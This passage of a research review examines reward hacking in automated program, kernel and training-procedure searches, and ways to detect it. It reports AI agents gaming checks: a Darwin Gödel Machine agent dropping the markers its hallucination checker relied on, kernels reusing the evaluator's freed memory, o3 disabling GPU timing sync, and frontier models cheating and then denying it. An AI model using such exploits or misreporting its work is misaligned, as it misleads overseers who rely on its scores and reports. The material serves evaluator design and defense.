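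In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared file checks, held-out tests and judge models. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution file, a test script and test cases with their answers, and it could read, edit or run anything there. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules.

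The researchers counted stored answers and altered tests as reward hacking. They put heuristic solutions in a separate category, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. The comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. The figures for the judge cover only Codex and Claude Code.

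| Check | Runs | False alarms | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 462 | 4 honest programs | 7 of 14 |
| Edited or deleted test files | 462 | 5 harmless deletions | Every stored answer |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | 3 honest programs | 2 of 12 |

The held-out check flagged any program that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. It flagged seven hacks, three heuristic solutions and four honest programs that were too slow or did not handle an unusual case. Each of those four failed only one hidden test. The check missed seven other hacks. Three of them failed the visible tests, which makes them less dangerous in a search. The other four passed every test, visible and hidden. Three heuristic solutions also did, because the hidden tests came from the same thin test suite as the visible ones.

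The file check found one real case, in which Gemini removed the time limit from the test script, although the solution it finally submitted was correct. The other alarms came from Gemini deleting the script after a correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up after itself.

GPT-5 read the problem statement and the finished program but not the test cases. One of its false alarms was a sound program with an adjustable parameter. Both of its misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, where code written to match the wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 and two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, missed nothing.

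Gabor and colleagues conclude that judge models are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little. Their conclusion is reasonable for short contest programs, but two misses in 12 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. People also reviewed the programs that an automated check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that got past all the checks could have been counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues note that judges did substantially worse on another benchmark, which involved changes to large codebases.

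### Code review inside the search

Ishibashi and colleagues at NEC ran their circle-packing searches in Vesper, a system that reviews every candidate during the run. A coding agent writes each candidate and can read the files, run the evaluator and debug its own code, whereas OpenEvolve gets each edit from a single call to the model. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars candidates flagged as exploits from becoming parents.

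The researchers tested Vesper with a stronger model, gpt-5.2-codex, and a cheaper one, gpt-5.1-codex-mini. They varied whether the review was on and whether the agents had access to a database of earlier attempts. Each condition had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens per experiment. The cheaper model was the reviewer throughout. For the runs without review, the researchers discarded every score above 3 before picking the best valid result.

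| Model writing the programs | Access to earlier attempts | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with review | Best valid score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without review, the highest raw score from the stronger model exceeded ten billion in both conditions. The best valid scores with and without review were equal in one condition, and the search without review did better in the other three. These results don't support the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that for this model "hack detection on outperforms off", a benefit they attribute to removing exploits from the parent pool.

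Review also used up part of the budget. With the stronger model, it cut the average number of programs by about a quarter in both conditions, from 742 to 568 in one and from 452 to 338 in the other. The researchers attribute the cheaper model's lower scores to the same overhead, but review cut that model's number of programs by only 3% and 8%. With only two runs per condition, chance explains the lower scores at least as well.

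The reviewer kept impossible scores out of the results. It flagged an average of 26 programs per run in one condition and 92 in the other, and the best remaining scores were all valid. But the cutoff at 3 also kept impossible scores out of the final choice, without any review. Nobody tested applying the cutoff during the search, which would keep those programs out of the parent pool too. A reviewer would then be needed only for exploits with believable scores, and the experiment gives no evidence about how well the reviewer finds those.

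The flag rates are also uncertain because the researchers report no human check of the reviewer's decisions, so some flagged programs may not have exploited the evaluator. The zero for the cheaper model comes from that model reviewing its own programs, and it might fail to recognize its own exploits. However, no run with the cheaper model produced an impossible score even without review, which partly resolves this doubt.

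A reviewer can read the agent's written reasoning as well as its code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), as quoted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of gaming episodes. A reviewer that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%. Using the reasoning for detection is safer than training on it, because penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

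### Review before execution

Vesper's reviewer reads a program after it has run. In *Frontis-MA1*, the review comes before the run, which saves more time when a candidate has to train a machine-learning model and may take minutes or hours to produce a result. The project trained a language model on machine-learning tasks drawn from a collection of 5,758. In each task, a program receives training data and test inputs and submits a file of predictions. An evaluator compares the predictions with answers the program can't see.

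Hiding the answers did not prevent gaming, because each task also includes a sample submission in the required format. For tasks built from past competitions, the construction process checks that the evaluator can score this sample. A program that shuffles the sample and submits it therefore gets a valid score without learning anything from the data. The reviewing model gave flagged attempts a reward of −0.5.

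A defence that needs no reviewer would be to score the sample file once and give no credit to any submission that doesn't clearly beat it. This catches the shuffle, but it also denies credit to legitimate programs that perform no better than the sample.

Whether to penalise an exploit or just reject it depends on how reliable the reviewer is. Suppose a shuffled file receives a reward of 0.05, while an honest attempt at a hard task receives 0.4 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.04. Cheating then has a slightly higher average reward. The table shows the average rewards when a reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts.

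| Share of exploits caught | Treatment of flagged attempts | Average for cheating | Average for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reward of 0 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 20% | Reward of −0.5 | −0.060 | 0.013 |
| 80% | Reward of 0 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 80% | Reward of −0.5 | −0.390 | 0.013 |

With a good reviewer, giving flagged attempts a reward of zero is enough to make honest work get a higher average reward than exploits. A penalty can make up for a weak reviewer, but it also lowers the reward for honest attempts flagged by mistake. With the penalty, if the reviewer wrongly flagged more than about 7% of honest attempts, their average reward would fall below zero, and the model would get a higher reward by submitting nothing.

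A penalty is usually less useful in an evolutionary search, which only has to keep the exploit from becoming a parent or appearing in a prompt, and can do so by rejecting it.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Even an accurate reviewer raises many false alarms when exploits are rare. In the EvilGenie comparison, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate programs and missed about 17% of hacks. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's study of GPT-5, which used more complex tasks, found the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The table applies both pairs of rates to a search with 1,000 candidates.

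| Exploits present | False-alarm rate | Exploits caught | Exploits missed | Honest candidates flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 8 | 2 | 10 | 46% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 8 | 2 | 46 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 83 | 17 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 83 | 17 | 41 | 67% |

Wrongly rejecting 46 legitimate candidates out of 990 slows a search only a little, because the search will usually produce similar programs again. Two missed exploits can do much more damage if their high scores make them frequent parents. If a reviewer has a 17% chance of missing each exploit, independently of the others, at least one of ten will get through about 84% of the time. It therefore makes sense to reject suspicious candidates during the search and accept some false alarms.

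The exception is a reviewer that makes the same mistake every time. If it always mistakes an unfamiliar but legitimate method for an exploit, the search can produce that method repeatedly and never keep it. The small rule set that Hodjat's team suspected and then proved correct could have been lost this way. The designer can store rejected programs and have a person read the few with the highest believable scores. The final winner is worth reading carefully even if it was never flagged, since it is only one program.

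In Vesper's runs with the stronger model, review added very roughly 16,000 to 29,000 tokens per program. A search can avoid most of this token use by reviewing only candidates that pass the checks that need less computation and score high enough to become frequent parents. Lower-ranked exploits will remain in the population, so the search has to review them if they are later promoted.

Designers can measure a reviewer's error rates before trusting it. The hand-written exploits from the pre-launch list make a good test when mixed with legitimate programs of similar length and style. The sample should be larger than might seem necessary, because a reviewer that catches all 20 planted exploits could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

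### Whether stronger models game more

The Vesper results suggest that stronger models game the evaluator more, though they cover only two models. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the need for detection grows with capability. But in one of their control conditions, OpenEvolve used the same gpt-5.2-codex through single calls and produced about 1,500 programs per run, and its best raw score, 2.54, was valid. So the model's ability to read and run the evaluation code may matter as much as its strength.

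Measurements across more models do not show a simple rise in reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) announced the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests that covers 20 models. Its reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The announcement gives rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Gray Swan calls these the lowest rates, but the tracker lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, which is lower than the highest of the five.

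*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, while the company's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Each developer's newer models thus cheated less. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be noise. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though the company says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a published conflict-of-interest policy.

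Gabor and colleagues found a similar decline when they tested ten models in the same set-up. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones gamed less, though there was no significant trend over time across all developers. They warn that the decline may partly reflect their fixed set of problems. A model that can solve a problem has less to gain from cheating on it, so gaming may now occur on harder tasks instead. An open-ended search is such a task, because it still selects for higher scores after honest improvements have become difficult.

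*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. This is consistent with Gray Swan's low rates, because the tasks differ and a model that cheats once in a hundred runs still counts as having cheated.

The results are easier to explain if a model's ability to find exploits is separate from its inclination to use them. A stronger model can find more exploits, but how often it uses them depends on its training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two fine-tuned models found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, one still gamed the evaluator about 25% of the time and the other less than 5%. Thaman found that a model trained with reinforcement learning gamed the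 evaluator substantially more than a sibling model on identical tasks. Developers can evidently use training to increase or reduce the inclination while ability keeps rising.

Even at a very low rate, a long search is likely to produce at least one exploit. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Faisal's account, at 0.8%. If each candidate independently had that chance of being an exploit, a search of 300 candidates would include at least one about 91% of the time. The actual rate in a search could be higher or lower than on Gray Swan's tasks. A designer can estimate it by having a person read a random sample of candidates from a short trial run, including low scorers.

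## Searching over agent programs and compute kernels

An AI agent consists of a language model and the code around it, often called a harness. The harness writes the prompts, gives the model tools such as a file editor, and controls what happens after each reply. A search can rewrite the harness without retraining the model. Ishibashi and colleagues mention one such search, Meta-Harness (2026), which beat the best hand-designed harness by 7.7 points on text classification. A search can also rewrite compute kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). A faster kernel makes a model cheaper to run and should leave its answers unchanged.

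Each benchmark task can take many calls to a model, so searches test agents on few tasks and the scores are noisy. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, the standard error is 16 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists further sources of randomness, including errors that accumulate over an agent's reasoning steps and early scores that lead the search to different designs. It concludes that the gains from automated agent design rarely justify the costs.

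Kernel scores are easier to repeat, but they combine a time measurement with a numerical comparison that has to tolerate rounding errors, and a candidate can exploit either one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests. The system (DGM) starts with one coding agent that can run shell commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, and a model reads the parent's test logs and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code. The modified copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

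He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for choosing parents. An agent with score s and c children is drawn with a probability proportional to

1 / [(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × (1 + c)]

If neither has children, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The archive and this selection rule are not part of the code that agents may edit.

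The DGM spends more evaluations on agents that look strong. On SWE-bench Verified, working agents get 10 tasks and then 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% of those 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two get another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, an agent must solve more than 40% of its first ten tasks to reach the 50-task stage. An agent with a true solve rate of 30% would reach that stage only about 15% of the time.

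After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best Polyglot agents on all 225 tasks in the benchmark, and the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. If the results on the original 50 tasks stayed the same, the best agent solved 19 of those and 50 (28.6%) of the other 175. The first agent solved about 14% of each group. The best agent's score on the 50 search tasks therefore overstated its success rate on the other tasks by roughly nine points, but it still solved twice as many of those as the first agent did.

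Tests on a different benchmark are also evidence that the gain was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the starting agent's 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent also outperformed the starting agent with models the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

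### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce false reports of tool use. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it made up a test run in which every test passed. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that co-developed the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

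To detect this, the agent's code added markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated those records would copy the markers into its text, where a checking function could find them. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without false calls. Only if the log was clean could it earn up to one more point, for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

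One agent, node 96, scored 1.67 without exploiting the check. Its lineage had tried measures such as deleting text that described tool calls the agent had not made. Another agent, node 114, reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and recorded tool calls in a new format. The model could still make up calls, but the checker could no longer detect them. A search that returned its top scorer would have chosen node 114 over node 96, which had partly solved the problem.

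The code comment beside the change describes only a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which could be routine tidying. The score would have risen whether or not the model meant to disable the check. Zhang and colleagues found the exploit because the archive keeps every code change. They had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and report that exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible.

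The agent's own code produced the markers, so hiding the checker did not protect them. The checker also treated missing markers as a sign of success. A safer evaluator would record each tool call outside the agent's code, compare that record with the model's claims, and reject any run whose record is missing.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by correlating each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, another system that edits its own code, it was 0.44 and 0.27.

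The HGM scores a potential parent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. The score is the number of tasks the whole clade has passed divided by the number it has attempted. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its four children solved 20 of 60 each, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its four children solved 30 of 60 each. A's own pass rate is higher, at 50% against 40%, but B's clade has passed 48% of its tasks and A's clade only 37%. The HGM would therefore usually pick B as the next parent.

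Clade scores correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The comparison still favours clades, because they pool many more test results than a single agent has. If half the variation in agents' own scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as about 0.35. Part of the mismatch may come from small samples rather than a real difference between coding skill and the ability to improve. A new agent has no descendants, so its own score is the HGM's only initial basis for evaluating it.

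The HGM also decides task by task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. With 800 task evaluations for each system, the HGM's best agent scored 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in processor time was clearer, at 517 hours for the HGM and 1,231 for the DGM.

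In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the improved agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in the Verified set. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so much of the gain carried over. They call this human-level agent design because SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system, solved 39.6% with the same model. But the difference between 40.1% and 39.6% is one task (83 versus 82), so the result shows rough parity at most.

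### What the edits contribute

He's reanalysis of six public DGM runs tests whether the agents' edits respond to the failures that prompt them. In most iterations, the DGM randomly picks one task the parent failed and uses its log to propose a change. If the log helps, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks the parent failed. Across 145 edits, children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. If seeing the log had raised the chance of repair by 8 percentage points, the test would have detected it about 89% of the time.

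A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. The average change in score was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. He estimates that up to 3.3 points of that spread came from evaluation noise, so most of the variation reflected real changes in performance that selection could build on.

He simulated the search with edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits. The median simulated run reached 51%, and the actual run reached 50%, so undirected edits and selection are enough to explain the rise. The gain could still be real, because selection can accumulate improvements that arise by chance. He took the simulation's settings from the same runs, so the close match is not an independent prediction.

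The simulation does weaken one explanation for the DGM's success. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, and they attribute its lower score of 39% to the lack of self-improvement. He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits, but agents that edited themselves produced working children in 49% of attempts, compared with 33% when the original agent made the edits. The original agent also became less reliable as the code it edited grew less like its own. Each version had one public run per benchmark, so chance could explain part of the difference between the final scores.

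The DGM prompted its agents to propose general improvements, which may be why their edits did not favour the failure they were shown. In He's own experiments with small models, feedback did guide some edits. One 4-billion-parameter model repaired a failed question 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category. Such repairs did not reliably improve scores on held-out questions.

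Small samples are still a problem in other recent systems. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a model that predicts how an edit will affect an agent's score. In the median run, the new agents' average success rate rose from 17.0% to 29.5%. But the researchers measured that rate on the same ten tasks used to decide which agents get a full evaluation, so it may partly reflect adaptation to those tasks.

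*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) tests agents that write mathematical proofs a program can check, and makes the benchmark harder as the agents improve. The best agent solved 45.1% of a fixed held-out set by generation 15, more than either of the two top agents from a search on 76 unchanging tasks. Held-out scores did not rise steadily during the run, because selection used the changing benchmark.

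### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a Sakana AI system that turns operations written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels for Nvidia GPUs. Language models write and rewrite the kernels, and an evolutionary search keeps the fast ones. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch, but outside analysts could not reproduce them, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

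Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited the evaluator's handling of memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that a kernel listed as 150 times faster was about three times slower.

An exploit of this kind can work without tampering. Suppose the evaluator computes the right answer with PyTorch, frees the memory that holds it, and then runs the candidate kernel. The candidate allocates memory for its output and receives the same block, which still contains the right answer. If the kernel does nothing, the evaluator records a correct result with almost no runtime. A kernel that computes the answer takes longer, so selection favours the one that does nothing.

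Sakana confirmed the memory exploit within days and said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company strengthened the evaluator and began revising its results. It apologised for the oversight in a longer statement, reposted on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page.

A rough calculation before publication could have shown that a 150-fold speed-up was suspect. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. If every entry above the diagonal is zero in both matrices, a kernel that skips the zeros needs about n³/6, which makes it at most about six times as fast. The remaining factor of 25 would have to come from better use of the hardware, which is possible only if the general routine was running at 4% of the hardware's capacity or less. Established matrix routines usually do far better than that on large matrices.

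### Checking the output and the time

Computers round numbers, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can give slightly different results. An evaluator therefore accepts small errors. An early version of KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used, tested five random inputs and allowed an absolute error of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. That tolerance is too loose for some operations. The average of a million random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically lies about 0.001 from zero, so a kernel that always returns zero will pass practically every time.

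A loose tolerance can also reward lower precision. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 often makes a kernel much faster but introduces rounding errors of up to about 0.05% or 0.4%, depending on the format. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the user needs, so the evaluator should state the required precision and set its tolerance to match.

Kernel run times are hard to measure correctly because a program that starts work on a GPU usually gets control back before the GPU has finished. An evaluator that stops the clock at that moment measures only the time needed to start the job. METR described a case in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to speed up a kernel, wrote a program that disabled the command that made the timer wait for the GPU. The program also searched the evaluator's memory for the answer already computed there and returned it.

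The table lists checks for these and related exploits.

| How a bad kernel scores well | Check |
|---|---|
| It leaves its output memory untouched | Fill that memory with invalid values first, and compute the right answer after the kernel has run |
| It returns zeros or another constant | Choose inputs with large and varied correct outputs, and submit an all-zero kernel as a test |
| It works only for the tested sizes or values | Test other sizes, ranges and random seeds that the search has not used |
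| It stores an answer and returns it again | Use new inputs for every timed run, and check the outputs of those same runs |
| It returns before the GPU has finished | Wait for all work on the GPU before stopping the clock |
| It alters the timer or the comparison | Keep both in a separate process that the kernel's code cannot change |

An accurately timed speed-up is still misleading if the kernel is compared with a slow program. Suppose an operation takes 8 milliseconds in plain PyTorch, 1 millisecond after PyTorch's own compiler has optimised it, and 0.8 milliseconds with the evolved kernel. The kernel is ten times as fast as plain PyTorch but only 1.25 times as fast as the compiled version, which is the one a careful engineer would use. The kernel and the program it is compared with also need a few untimed runs first, because a first run may include compilation.

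Comparing a kernel's recorded time with the minimum time needed to move its data can catch errors that these checks miss. Adding two 4,096 × 4,096 arrays of 32-bit numbers means reading about 134 million bytes and writing 67 million. On a GPU that moves 2 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.1 milliseconds. If the evaluator records 0.01 milliseconds for data that cannot fit in the GPU's fast cache, the kernel has skipped work or the timer is wrong.

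### Results under stricter tests

Later in 2025, Lange and colleagues released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They argued that existing kernel benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and tested too few conditions. The new benchmark varies the test conditions and includes the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a model's weights during training. The revised search also asks language models to look for incorrect kernels before running them on a GPU. Under these stricter tests, the search still found kernels that beat PyTorch on practical operations.

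For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR removed flawed tasks from KernelBench and added newer ones. The best model it tested achieved an average speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests what size of gain was plausible at the time, but the gap between 1.8 and the 10 to 100 times Sakana claimed does not measure the effect of the exploits, because the two projects used different models and tasks.

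Reward hacking also remains a problem on KernelBench and on GSO, the software-speed benchmark, as described earlier.

### Gains measured in use

Google reports that several programs evolved by AlphaEvolve continued to perform well outside the search. According to Novikov and colleagues, one helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free, which leaves that capacity unusable. The evolved rule assigns jobs so that less capacity is lost this way. The researchers first tested it in a simulator, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulation. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet.

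AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel divides large matrix multiplications into tiles, and the search evolved the rule that chooses the tile sizes. Google's researchers collected matrix sizes from real use, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the engineers' rule, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time.

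The same paper reports a 32% speed-up for a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel that helps a model relate the words in a text to one another. The search checked each program against the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

These results are more convincing than a benchmark score because Google would notice if jobs ran short of memory or training took longer than expected. The tile rule is also unlikely to cause wrong answers, since it changes how the kernel divides its work and leaves the calculation the same apart from rounding. But Google is the only source for these figures, and it sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Outsiders could time a published kernel, but they cannot measure the savings across Google's data centres.

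## Searching over training procedures for AI models

A search can also look for better ways to train AI models. Each candidate is a training procedure, which combines data, an objective and settings such as the learning rate. An AI agent proposes a procedure, writes the code and trains a small model. An evaluator scores the model or its predictions, and the agent uses the score to plan its next attempt. Several agents often work in parallel and share code and results through a forum. A lucky result or an exploit can spread through that forum, much as it does through the prompts of an evolutionary search.

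These loops usually have no fixed rule for choosing parents, because the agents decide which earlier results to build on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this suits training research. If a good idea fails because a bad setting made training unstable, an evolutionary search uses only the low score and may drop the idea. An agent can find the cause in the training logs, fix the setting and try again. The researchers base this claim on development runs and did not test it at full scale. Agents apply much the same selection pressure as an evolutionary search, since they also keep whatever scores best.

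### Why each method gets few seeds

Averaging over random seeds reduces the effect of luck on a procedure's score, but each seed requires another training run. If the noise is twice the smallest improvement worth finding, a reliable comparison takes about 22 runs of each procedure, or 44 in total. That is under four hours of computing at five minutes per run, 22 hours at half an hour per run and 88 hours at two hours per run.

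Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe two systems whose experiments differ greatly in length. Autoresearch, a loop that works on a very small language model, limits each experiment to five minutes, which makes it practical to repeat them. Their own system trains a model with 30 billion parameters, and a single run can occupy a cluster of GPUs for weeks, so they had to treat seed noise as a limit on what they could learn from the search.

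Results also vary between whole searches. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports one search run under four set-ups, for example with and without internet access. The best scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, but repeated runs of one set-up differed by even more. The paper therefore treats the ranking of the set-ups as only suggestive.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

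In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chat replies people would prefer.

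The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. PGR magnifies noise, because in this example a difference of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05.

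Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model calls. In the example above, those scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the comparison is uneven because the agents could invent methods and submit to the evaluator as often as they liked.

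The evaluator used questions that nobody had trained on, including some from different datasets. But the agents received a score on those questions after every submission, so the questions became part of the search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best score found during the search, and some of it may be luck.

As a better test, the researchers applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat data to two other tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. The method with the best chat score worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relies on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker there. This is good evidence that at least one method didn't just exploit quirks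 of the chat data, although with retuning, luck could have played some part.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the search, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own leaning. In production it improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured those leanings poorly, since they tried only one simple way of prompting the model to choose.

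### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and submission limits

The mathematics and coding tasks were unsuitable for the search itself because the agents found ways to score well without solving the research problem. On mathematics, they exploited the fact that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. If six of ten proposed solutions give the answer 12, a program can mark those six as right without using the weak teacher or the student.

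The researchers took the coding solutions from many different language models so that one model's style would not reveal the answer. But the agents grouped the solutions by the model that seemed to have written them, and worked out which groups contained more correct code. They also wrote and ran tests for the solutions, which is a sensible way to check code but doesn't help researchers learn how to train a strong model with a weak one.

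Some agents picked lucky seeds by training models with many random seeds, keeping the one with the best score and using it to train the next generation. Suppose a method produces models with an average true accuracy of 70%, seeds vary this by a standard deviation of 2 points, and the choice of test questions adds noise of the same size. The best of 20 seeds then scores about 75.3% on average. That model's true accuracy is about 72.6%, because on average half of its lead comes from the seed and half from the test noise. Rerunning the method with a new seed would still give an average of 70%.

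Picking a seed is reasonable if the goal is one good model and a fresh test confirms the choice, but it is misleading if other people will reuse the method. One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, avoids the problem by training a model with each of 16 seeds and combining all their predictions.

Agents also used the evaluator's scores to recover some of the hidden labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

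Limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits. This is partly because the inflation of the best score through luck grows slowly with the number of attempts, so cutting submissions from 1,000 to ten only about halves it. An evaluator that reports only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, would reveal less with each submission but would not stop an agent from using a shortcut in the data.

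### Scoring ten alignment failures

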